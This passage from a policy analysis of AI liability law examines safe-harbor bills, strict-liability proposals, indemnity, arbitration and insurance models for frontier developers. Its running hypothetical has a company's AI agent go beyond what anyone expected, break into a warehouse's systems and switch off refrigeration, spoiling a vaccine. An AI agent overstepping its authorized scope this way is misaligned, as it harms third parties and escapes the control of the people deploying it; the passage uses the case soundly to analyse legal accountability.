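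The law has a small effect on lawsuits. When someone sues over harm from AI, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts already treat evidence of compliance in much this way, but a defendant will no longer have to argue that the audit is relevant. The rule covers these audits whatever their result, so plaintiffs could try to use one that found problems. Failing to meet one of the agency's standards does not by itself make a company liable.

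Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Registration could help a jury decide how much weight an audit deserves. A 2026 Virginia law only orders a study of independent verification organizations, according to PolicyRisk, while Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would create a license for them.

### Protection for publishing information

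Two other bills would ask for disclosure instead of certification. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It covers errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use to serve clients. Under U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for these errors if it published three things before release:

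- a model card, which describes the training data, test results and limitations
- the model specification, which includes hidden instructions that shape the model's behavior
- clear documentation of known failures for the professionals who use the product

The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. No official would review the documents first. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. But the bill defines an error partly as a false or misleading output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so it would protect careless developers.

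Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that its software misses fractures in young children. The bill would give it 30 days to update its documents. If the software missed a child's fracture on June 20, the family could not sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless or worse. They could sue the doctor, who might answer that the published documents did not mention the problem. If the jury agreed that the doctor had been careful, the family would bear the loss. If the developer missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only if the delay caused the harm.

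Lummis says the bill "doesn’t create blanket immunity" and leaves professionals responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025)). But its immunity is not limited to claims by the professional's clients, so if an engineer relied on faulty software to design a bridge that collapsed, drivers on the bridge might also be unable to sue the developer.

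Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the bill, tentatively endorsed it because it encourages transparency. According to VentureBeat (2025), he worried that companies could redact too much, that 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability. Companies with the most to hide may find secrecy the most attractive option. The bill has not left its Senate committee and will lapse in January.

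In 2026, the Illinois General Assembly considered much broader protection in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444. The bill would protect a frontier developer from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It would cover disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as acts by a model that would be crimes if a person committed them. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on its tests. It would lose the protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

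The developer would write the protocol itself, and nobody would have to approve it. The bill lists subjects the protocol must cover, such as testing and security, but does not require any particular level of safety. It also requires the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a developer that later stopped monitoring for misuse might keep its protection. Another provision treats a company with a suitable federal testing agreement as meeting all the conditions for protection. Read literally, this might mean that even a reckless developer would owe nothing. A court would probably reject that reading, but a developer could argue for it.

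OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. The bill missed several extended deadlines and returned to the Senate's assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

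| Scheme | What the developer does | Who checks | What it receives | What ends or defeats protection | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act | Applies and carries insurance | Homeland Security | Liability capped at the insurance; for certified products, a presumed complete defense | Expiry of the cap; fraud or willful misconduct in the application, for the defense | Victims |
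| Scherer | Submits code and test results | A new agency | Negligence instead of strict liability | Uncertified changes | Victims who cannot prove negligence; a public fund if companies are insolvent |
| Ball | Passes yearly audits | Licensed private bodies | Immunity for others' misuse | Gross negligence, recklessness or deceit; loss of the certificate or the certifier's license | Victims, if the misuser cannot pay |
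| SB 813 (March 2025) | Gets its model or application certified | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | Full defense, also for deployers | Intentional misconduct; decertification | Victims |
| RISE Act | Publishes model documents | Nobody in advance | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness or willful misconduct; a late update that causes harm | A careless professional, or otherwise the victim |
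| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes its own safety protocol and test report | Nobody in advance | Immunity for the largest disasters | Intent or recklessness | Victims |

### Is the bargain worth it?

The main argument for these schemes is predictability. Ball expects that without such a scheme, judges and juries with no special expertise will write the first real standards for frontier AI, in whatever cases happen to reach them. He fears that a single bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China. Scherer, like Justice Scalia in *Riegel*, trusts an agency more than a jury to judge a product's overall safety, and he adds that jurors hear from experts hired by each side.

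Ball also points out that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. By most estimates, about half of the money goes to lawyers and other costs. The federal program for people injured by vaccines, which replaces most lawsuits against manufacturers, delivers an estimated 85 percent of the money to victims. But Ball's plan includes no such fund for victims of misuse, so his figures support a compensation program more than they support immunity.

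Protection from lawsuits also gives developers a reason to volunteer for review. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told MeriTalk that an optional certificate should count in a negligence case as proof that the developer met a standard of care. This argument for protection is strong while the United States has no permit law. Under a permit law, developers would have to submit to review to sell their products, so the government would not need to offer protection to persuade them.

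Legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold criticized safe harbors in comments to a California working group on AI (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). They argue that nobody yet knows how large the risks of AI are or which precautions work. Under ordinary liability, what a company pays depends on the harm that occurs. A safe harbor instead sets in advance what a company must do to be excused, such as completing an annual audit or publishing a document. They add that granting immunity for measures as light as disclosure and outside verification would be historically unusual.

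Weil and Arnold think there may be a case for limiting liability where people are often injured even when everyone takes proper care, as in medicine, because the wrong party will often be blamed in lawsuits. They think excessive litigation is least likely over extreme disasters, which are rare and easy to recognize. By that reasoning, the RISE Act protects developers in a more suitable area than the Illinois bill does. Weil told Munis that the Illinois approach was "pretty indefensible".

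The dispute over victims is sharpest when they have no connection to the developer. In the comments on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a critic pointed out that a bystander never agreed to any contract and that somebody has to bear the loss. He thought it wrong to make the bystander bear it, and also inefficient, because the developer could have made its product safer and the bystander could not. Another reader said contracts cannot solve the problem of harm to a bystander that the system's user could not reasonably have foreseen, or of misuse by people who could never pay for the harm themselves.

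Ball replied that safety advocates concentrate on harm to third parties and neglect nearly everything else, and that contracts can help with some of it. He warned that if the law allowed lawsuits only over catastrophes, lawyers would quickly stretch the definition to cover ordinary accidents. He also cited a large body of research that he says casts serious doubt on whether tort liability makes companies more careful.

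Contracts would not help the warehouse, which has no dealings with Larkspur. The research on deterrence is mixed, but the medical devices that companies introduced during or after major litigation were safer. Ball's doubt about deterrence is also hard to reconcile with his own plan, in which developers accept audits to avoid lawsuits. A company could want to avoid paying damages without becoming more careful, but one that would accept audits to avoid lawsuits would probably change some of its safety practices too.

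### Weaker forms of protection

Ball suggests ways to soften his plan. The immunity could cover only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer might have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, a rebuttable presumption could replace the immunity for all claims, though Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

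The effect of a limit depends on whether the protection applies above or below it. Suppose misuse of Larkspur's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $300 million disaster and a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $2 billion one. The expected losses are $3 million and $10 million a year. A precaution costing $4 million a year would halve both risks, so it is worth taking, and Larkspur would be negligent without it. Suppose also that the rules below cover both kinds of disaster, that no certifier requires the precaution, that skipping it would not be grossly negligent or reckless, and that victims always sue and win if Larkspur was negligent.

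| Rule | Expected yearly damages if Larkspur skips the precaution | Does Larkspur take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $13 million | Yes |
| Ball's full immunity | $0 | No |
| Ball's immunity, only below $500 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | $3 million | No |

Larkspur would owe nothing if it took the precaution, so it compares the $4 million cost with the damages it would avoid. Ball's limit gives Larkspur nearly as much reason to prevent a disaster as it has now, while protecting it from smaller claims. The Illinois bill instead protects developers when the harm is largest, so a careless developer would have to pay if its model injured 99 people but not if it injured 100.

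A limit is also hard to apply, as Ball acknowledges. Whether the immunity applies depends on the amount of damage, which courts usually measure at the end of a lawsuit. He would have the statute name a neutral third party to estimate it earlier. For a cyberattack that interrupted thousands of businesses, that estimate could be almost as contentious as the lawsuit it was meant to avoid.

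## Which proposals keep or increase liability for permit holders?

Under some proposals, a developer would need the government's permission to sell its model and would still have to pay people the model harmed, in some cases without proof of carelessness. The proposals with the most detailed liability rules do not include a permit, but a permit law could operate alongside them.

### Permits and lawsuits in one proposal

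In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, lists its first two pillars as a licensing regime under an independent oversight body and legal accountability for harms. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would need a license, and keeping it would depend on their risk management, data governance and incident reporting. According to DataGuidance, companies would also be liable "through oversight body enforcement and private rights of action". A private right of action lets an injured person sue under the statute itself.

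The framework would have let people sue over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. It would also have clarified that AI falls outside Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It did not settle whether a plaintiff would have to prove carelessness, a defect or only harm.

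Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Instead, testing and liability went into separate bills. In September 2025, he and Hawley introduced the testing bill, the Risk Evaluation Act. Hawley joined Senator Dick Durbin on the liability bill, the AI LEAD Act.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill includes both permits and a title on liability. The tier that triggers its permit requirement could also trigger a stricter liability rule, which would give a developer a second reason to dispute its tier.

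According to Broadband Breakfast, Rep. Jayapal's charter framework would legally require companies to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm, and state attorneys general could enforce that duty. An injured person might try to use a breach of the duty to prove negligence, but the duty is probably worded too generally to support negligence per se.

The SAFE AI Act draft would change tort law more. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues call an ambitious liability regime. On that description, a plaintiff would have to prove that the model acted, that the action was unintended and that it caused the harm. The developer's level of care and the results of the government's tests would not matter.

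If the hospital had listed a shared server and the agent had gone further than anyone expected, the warehouse could win under this rule by showing that the agent got in and switched off the refrigeration. The case is harder if the hospital deliberately aimed the agent at the warehouse, because the hospital intended the break-in and Larkspur did not. If only the developer's intentions count, Larkspur would pay for its customers' crimes. If the user's intentions count too, the warehouse would have to sue the hospital or prove that Larkspur was negligent.

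The hospital would probably not be a third party, so if the agent damaged the hospital's network, the hospital would have to rely on its contract. The rule best fits an event like the Hugging Face breach, where the model was unreleased and the victim was a stranger. The sponsors could still define whose intentions matter. When they published their outline in November, Rep. Don Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

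### Licensing the engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes licensing AI engineers instead of models or companies. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, she argues that engineers build unsafe systems partly because their employers tell them to. Commercial AI engineers would need accredited training and a license, and independent professional bodies would write codes of conduct. Engineers who broke the code could lose their licenses. Courts would judge engineering decisions by a malpractice standard.

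In malpractice cases, courts usually judge professionals by what others in the profession customarily do. An engineer who skipped a standard isolation test could be liable if an expert testified that competent engineers run it. But an engineer who followed accepted practice would normally win, even if the whole profession was careless, whereas the owner in the 1932 tugboat case lost despite following industry custom.

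A license would also help an engineer refuse a dangerous order, because obeying could end the engineer's career. Under ordinary employment law, the company would still pay for mistakes its engineers made at work. But AI engineering changes so quickly that it has few settled customs to serve as a standard for judging malpractice. Malpractice duties also run mainly to clients and patients, so lawmakers would have to extend them to third parties such as the warehouse.

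### Strict liability for dangerous activity

Gabriel Weil, who criticized safe harbors with Mackenzie Arnold, would rely more on lawsuits. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. In a commentary published by LawAI in May 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, he wrote that he would not rely on safety plans alone because he wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, not merely what would stop the attorney general from proving that they had fallen short of their commitments.

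Strict liability doesn't help with a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the larger risk, even if nobody acted maliciously. Suppose a flaw in Larkspur's agent creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster, and a 1-in-20 chance of an accident like the warehouse's. The disaster's expected cost is $50 million a year. To make Larkspur pay that much on average through the smaller accidents, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after each one.

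That is 250 times the value of the spoiled vaccine, far above the single-digit limit from *State Farm*. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But the potential harm in that case was easier to estimate than the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a billion-dollar award based on a contested estimate would probably be overturned on appeal.

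The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, put part of this approach into a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would be liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". A plaintiff would have to prove that a frontier model caused one of the following:

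- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The model bill is nearly the reverse of Illinois SB 3444. A permit would be no defense under it, because the developer's care would be irrelevant. The bill probably would not apply to the warehouse's case, since the loss was too small, so the warehouse would have to use existing law, which the bill preserves.

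The thresholds may cover more than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Deaths count together if one developer's models cause them within any 12 months, even in unrelated incidents. If 200 million people used a chatbot and its medical advice caused one death for every 2 million users, the total would reach 100. The developer would then be strictly liable for each of those deaths, although nobody could have known after the first few that the rule would apply.

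The right to sue needs redrafting. It belongs to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but one person's injuries cannot meet a threshold of 100 deaths. A court would probably let anyone injured in such a disaster sue, though a developer could argue that the literal wording doesn't allow it.

If a state passed the bill, federal law might also displace it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred state laws that specifically regulate model development, and the model bill names development as the dangerous activity. A state could reduce that risk by applying strict liability only to release and use.

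In a statement to the Senate, LawAI recommended making developers and some deployers strictly liable for a narrower set of harms, those caused by attacks on critical infrastructure or by biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This would leave ordinary accidents to negligence law and avoid the need to count deaths over a year. But it would mostly cover deliberate attacks, where a developer has the strongest argument that someone else was to blame.

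### Can an approved activity be abnormally dangerous?

Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. A developer with a permit would argue that its activity does not meet the risk requirement, because officials tested its model, imposed conditions and found the remaining risk acceptable. Under an older version of the Restatement, which many courts still follow, judges also consider the activity's value to the community. A regulator that had weighed benefits against catastrophic risk, as the July FRONTIER text would require verifiers to do, would have made much the same comparison.

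American courts have nevertheless imposed strict liability on licensed activities. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), a shell from a Fourth of July fireworks show exploded near the crowd and injured two spectators. Washington State required a license for such shows and regulated them in detail, but its supreme court still held Pyrodyne strictly liable and treated the regulations as evidence that fireworks displays were dangerous. In *Silkwood*, the trial judge let the jury consider strict liability against a company with a federal license to handle plutonium. Lawmakers also applied strict liability to early aviation, as law professor Bryan Choi notes in DT Next's *Product liability*. Most states later dropped that rule as flying became safer and more common.

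The Restatement exempts people who carry on a dangerous activity because the law obliges them to. A railroad that must accept hazardous cargo may qualify. A permit holder such as Larkspur normally doesn't, because its permit allows it to sell its agent but doesn't require it to.

What officials learn during approval could still affect whether a court applies strict liability. If they found that careful monitoring would prevent nearly all accidents, a court might decide that negligence was enough. Judge Richard Posner reasoned this way in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a leaking railroad tank car. He found that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so strict liability wasn't needed to make companies ship less of the chemical or reroute it. The argument for strict liability is stronger when a model misbehaves for reasons its engineers can't explain,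 since more care might not have helped.

The fairness question is harder. A developer can argue that the government accepted the risk on the public's behalf, so the public should share the loss. The developer may also have spent heavily on permit conditions it thought unnecessary. Diamantis, an Iowa law professor, warns that strict liability would reduce innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*.

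The reply is that officials who approve an activity decide whether it may go ahead, not who should bear the losses. The warehouse had no part in the decision and earned nothing from the agent. It usually could not recover from the regulator either, because federal law protects most policy judgments from suit, although *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) let a family sue over a polio vaccine because officials had allegedly licensed it in violation of a mandatory rule. If Larkspur were also protected, the warehouse could sue only the hospital, which might have done nothing wrong.

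Weil's answer to the innovation objection is that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is persuasive when a developer earns most of the value it creates. The chemical-plant developer in the earlier example did not, and full liability shut down a product whose benefits exceeded its costs. A legislature worried about such cases could tax or subsidize developers according to their products' wider benefits, but it would need to estimate those benefits.

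It seems that approval should not prevent compensation, though it is a good reason to limit punishment. A statute could make Larkspur pay for the vaccine regardless of fault and bar punitive damages if it had obeyed its permit and disclosed what it knew. Barring punitive damages would give up Weil's method of making developers face the cost of larger disasters, so the statute would have to rely more on the permit and its financial conditions to address catastrophic risk.

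Diamantis proposes a middle course, in which an algorithm counts as negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for humans and AI doing the same work. Suppose human testers accidentally enter the wrong network 90 times in 90,000 tests, and AI agents do so 30 times in 10,000. The combined rate is 1.2 per 1,000, so an agent with a rate of 3 per 1,000 would count as negligent. The standard rises as agents improve, and a permit authority could collect the figures. The test would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there would be no rate to compare.

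### Treating AI as a product

Under ordinary product liability, plaintiffs must prove that a product was defective, and some proposals would make that easier. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the companion to its catastrophe bill, would classify a frontier model as a product even when the company delivers it as an online service. The developer would be the manufacturer unless someone else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as an alteration, and the developer would have to prove that the exception applies.

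Courts would decide whether a model was defective by considering whether people could realistically control it, how well the developer secured it, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. Complying with regulations "does not by itself defeat liability" under the bill. This is close to the usual American rule, but it would prevent a court from treating a permit as conclusive, even where Geistfeld thinks one should be. Developers would have to keep test results and activity logs for six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, a court could assume that they would have hurt its case.

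Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), plaintiffs would not have to show that a safer alternative was available if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also cover financial harm, so the warehouse could seek the $600,000 it spent on its investigation even if the agent had damaged nothing.

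Two proposals from October 2026 deal specifically with agents. Rep. Trahan, the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released one of them, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), as a separate discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Congress could therefore pass the FRONTIER Act without the CLAIM Act.

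The other is Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking law to agents. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to use reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. If Larkspur had a permit, the dangerous-capability tests in its application would show that it knew what the agent could do, while officials' approval of its safeguards would help show that they were reasonable.

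### Who ends up paying

A liability rule determines whom the victim can sue, but who ultimately pays often depends on contracts. If two companies are jointly liable, the victim can collect the whole loss from either, and that company can then seek the other's share. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury values the spoiled vaccine at $4 million and finds Larkspur 40 percent responsible and the hospital 60 percent.

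| Situation | Larkspur pays | Hospital pays | Warehouse loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, no indemnity clause | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $0 |
| Both can pay, hospital indemnifies Larkspur | $0 | $4 million | $0 |
| Hospital has only $500,000, joint liability | $3.5 million | $500,000 | $0 |
| Hospital has only $500,000, each owes only its share | $1.6 million | $500,000 | $1.9 million |

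Joint liability protects the warehouse when the hospital can't pay. An indemnity clause doesn't affect the warehouse here, but it removes Larkspur's financial reason to make the agent safer. Indemnity clauses matter in practice because developers write the standard terms. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one leading provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

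Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would void clauses that make others indemnify a frontier developer. The product bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for a defective model to the extent that each helped cause the harm. The catastrophe bill would make only the developers in the model's chain of development strictly liable, exempting deployers, cloud providers and users. In its summary of that bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Exempting deployers concentrates that incentive on the companies that can change the model. A careless deployer, such as a hospital, would still face an ordinary negligence claim.

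Blackburn's draft would make a developer and a deployer jointly liable if both contributed to the harm. A deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would count as a developer. The AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's bill in the U.S. Congress, would sometimes let a plaintiff sue the deployer instead of the developer. The deployer would then be liable to the same extent as the developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary. This could help someone harmed by a foreign model whose developer has no American assets, but it would also make a deployer such as a hospital liable for design choices it never saw.

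Forced arbitration sends a dispute to a private arbitrator, often confidentially and without a class action. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would both bar courts from enforcing contract terms that waive a person's rights. The institute's bills would let people sue in court even if they had agreed to arbitrate, but a state probably can't do that for most commercial contracts. The Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017). Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for sexual assault and harassment claims. A federal permit law could make another, or it could clearly authorize officials to require permit holders to leave arbitration clauses out of their contracts.

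Arbitration clauses and liability caps would not bind the warehouse. They matter most to customers, including a hospital whose own patients the agent harmed.

### OpenAI's liability principle

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, which would have CAISI evaluate models before release, also supports liability for severe harms and opposes a blanket safe harbor. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability would give the blueprint's other obligations consequences, but it criticizes OpenAI for reducing liability to a single principle. A workable rule would have to define severe harm, decide whether a victim must prove carelessness, and specify how courts should treat a favorable CAISI evaluation.

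A company that opposes "blanket" immunity can still support narrower protection. OpenAI did so when it favored Illinois SB 3444, although the bill's protection covered disasters that most people would call severe.

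## Should permit holders have to carry insurance, and who pays beyond it?

A permit law can require a developer to prove, before it starts, that it could pay for the harm it might cause. Lawyers call this financial responsibility. A developer usually proves it with insurance, though a bond or the developer's own assets may also be enough. The requirement matters most for a developer that could cause more harm than it can pay for.

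For ordinary accidents, an insurance requirement would probably work for AI much as it does for cars and rockets. For catastrophes, insurers now sell only a small fraction of the coverage a legislature would want, so the law would also have to specify who pays the rest.

### The terms of an insurance condition

The federal rules for commercial rocket launches are a useful model because they deal with each part of the condition separately. *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (2006) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it can pay before it begins a licensed launch.

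**Amount.** The FAA sets the amount of insurance for each license by estimating the "maximum probable loss". For harm to outsiders, this is the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring. The FAA can't require more than $500 million of insurance for this harm, or more than the world market offers at a reasonable cost.

At least 30 days before the launch, the company files proof of insurance, which consists of a certificate signed by its insurer and a broker's opinion that the policy meets the rules. A company that wants to use something other than insurance must file 60 days before the launch and explain how it would pay claims.

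**Exclusions.** Each policy must list what it doesn't cover, which would be especially important for AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some new AI policies cover only a model that the buyer has declared, used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain. Larkspur updates its agent constantly, so it could hold a valid policy that didn't cover the version that spoiled the warehouse's vaccine.

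A launch company's insurer must pay victims even if the company broke the policy's terms, stopped paying premiums or went bankrupt. Nobody may cancel or reduce the cover early without 30 days' notice and the FAA's express approval. A company that breaks the rules can lose its license.

An AI permit would need to require insurance for longer than an orbital launch does. Launch insurance can end about 30 days after the rocket releases its payload, but people may use a model for years after its developer publishes the weights. The permit could require the developer to stay insured for a fixed period after publishing them, though few insurers would want to sell that cover.

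Weil and Arnold point out that liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so an insurance requirement can't replace liability if legislators grant immunity.

### Launch companies

If claims from a space launch exceed the required insurance, the federal government may pay up to $1.5 billion more in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. It does not pay for willful misconduct, and Congress must first approve the money. The launch company is responsible for claims above the federal limit, as Cackley of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress.

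The launch license does not limit what outsiders can claim. The companies involved must waive claims against one another, so a satellite owner can't sue the launch company for losing its satellite.

In testimony more than a decade ago, GAO said no outsider's claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance. It also warned that the FAA had not updated crucial parts of its method for calculating probable loss since 1988. If the estimate is too low, the company buys too little insurance and taxpayers bear more of the risk. Congress has kept renewing the federal commitment, most recently through September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

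### Nuclear plants

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. One pool of insurers sells all of it, at an average of about $1.5 million a year per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The owners of all 95 reactors in the program pay into a second layer only if an accident costs more than $500 million. They then owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total.

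A court can add a 5 percent surcharge if the two layers may not be enough. The total, a little over $16 billion, is also the legal limit on liability. Owners contribute the same amount for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a careful owner pays as much per reactor as a careless one.

The act also channels payment through the plant's cover, which protects anyone who turns out to be liable, including a supplier of a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out which company can pay. In the most serious accidents, operators must waive most of their defenses, which makes them strictly liable.

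Claims from the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, never reached the second layer of coverage. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Regulators decided that the accident did not meet the test for waiving defenses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as paying a third layer. The commission itself says only that Congress would decide whether victims needed more relief, so payment above the limit is not guaranteed.

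### Driverless vehicles and vaccines

California requires a company that tests or deploys driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance. The permit does not change the company's liability, so an injured person can sue for more. Cruise, which was backed by General Motors, reportedly settled with the pedestrian its car had dragged for between $8 million and $12 million. A start-up with only the required coverage might not have been able to pay that much.

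In Britain, by contrast, a 2018 law requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to pay the victim directly when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an approval system, which requires the company responsible for how an approved vehicle drives to be in good financial standing. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience to judge it by.

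A similar rule would help the warehouse, because the hospital's insurer would pay for the vaccine and then argue with Larkspur about whose fault it was. Britain can do this because drivers already have to insure their vehicles. An AI law would first have to require businesses that run agents to carry insurance, or perhaps only those that let agents act on other people's computers or equipment.

The United States compensates people injured by childhood vaccines from a public fund. Congress created the program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. The fund is paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person files a claim against the government and doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it.

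People must apply to the program before suing a manufacturer. They may reject its decision and go to court, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court barred claims that a vaccine's design was defective. By 2025, the program had compensated more than 12,000 people and paid out more than $5 billion. Awards for pain and suffering are still limited to $250,000, the cap Congress set in 1986, and many claims take years to resolve.

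The fund depends on a short list of products and recognizable injuries. AI harms range from bad medical advice to a blackout, so no single table of injuries could cover them all. A fund might suit one narrow category, such as the cost of replacing stolen credentials after an AI-assisted break-in.

| System | Required cover | Who pays above it | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | $500 million per site, plus up to $158 million per reactor after an accident | Congress, if it chooses | Limits it and channels payment to the plants' cover |
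| US launches | Calculated loss, up to $500 million | Government, if Congress approves, then the launch company | Leaves outsiders' claims alone |
| California driverless cars | $5 million | The company | Leaves it alone |
| British self-driving vehicles | Compulsory motor insurance | Whoever was at fault | Channels the victim's claim to the insurer |
| US childhood vaccines | None, but a tax on each dose | Public fund | Channels claims to the fund and limits later lawsuits |

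### What insurers will cover in 2026

A business's ordinary insurance policy may cover harm from an AI system because nobody thought to exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers are starting to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In January 2026, the organization that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. The insurer Berkley's version excludes claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward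 step" and said it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

A few companies sell policies written for AI, but they cover small amounts. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That would easily cover the warehouse's losses but is a tenth of what each nuclear site carries. George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo told the paper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

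Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents, agree on definitions and test AI systems themselves. Trout and some of his co-authors work for an AI insurance start-up, so they have a commercial reason to be optimistic.

A permit law that required $500 million of cover now could therefore stop everyone except companies rich enough to insure themselves. Following the launch rules, the law could instead cap the requirement at what the market offers at a reasonable cost. The requirement could then start near $50 million and rise as insurers gain confidence.

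### Trout's nuclear model for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear liability system to frontier developers. The law would define "Critical AI Occurrences" as events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable for them, and nobody else could be sued. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

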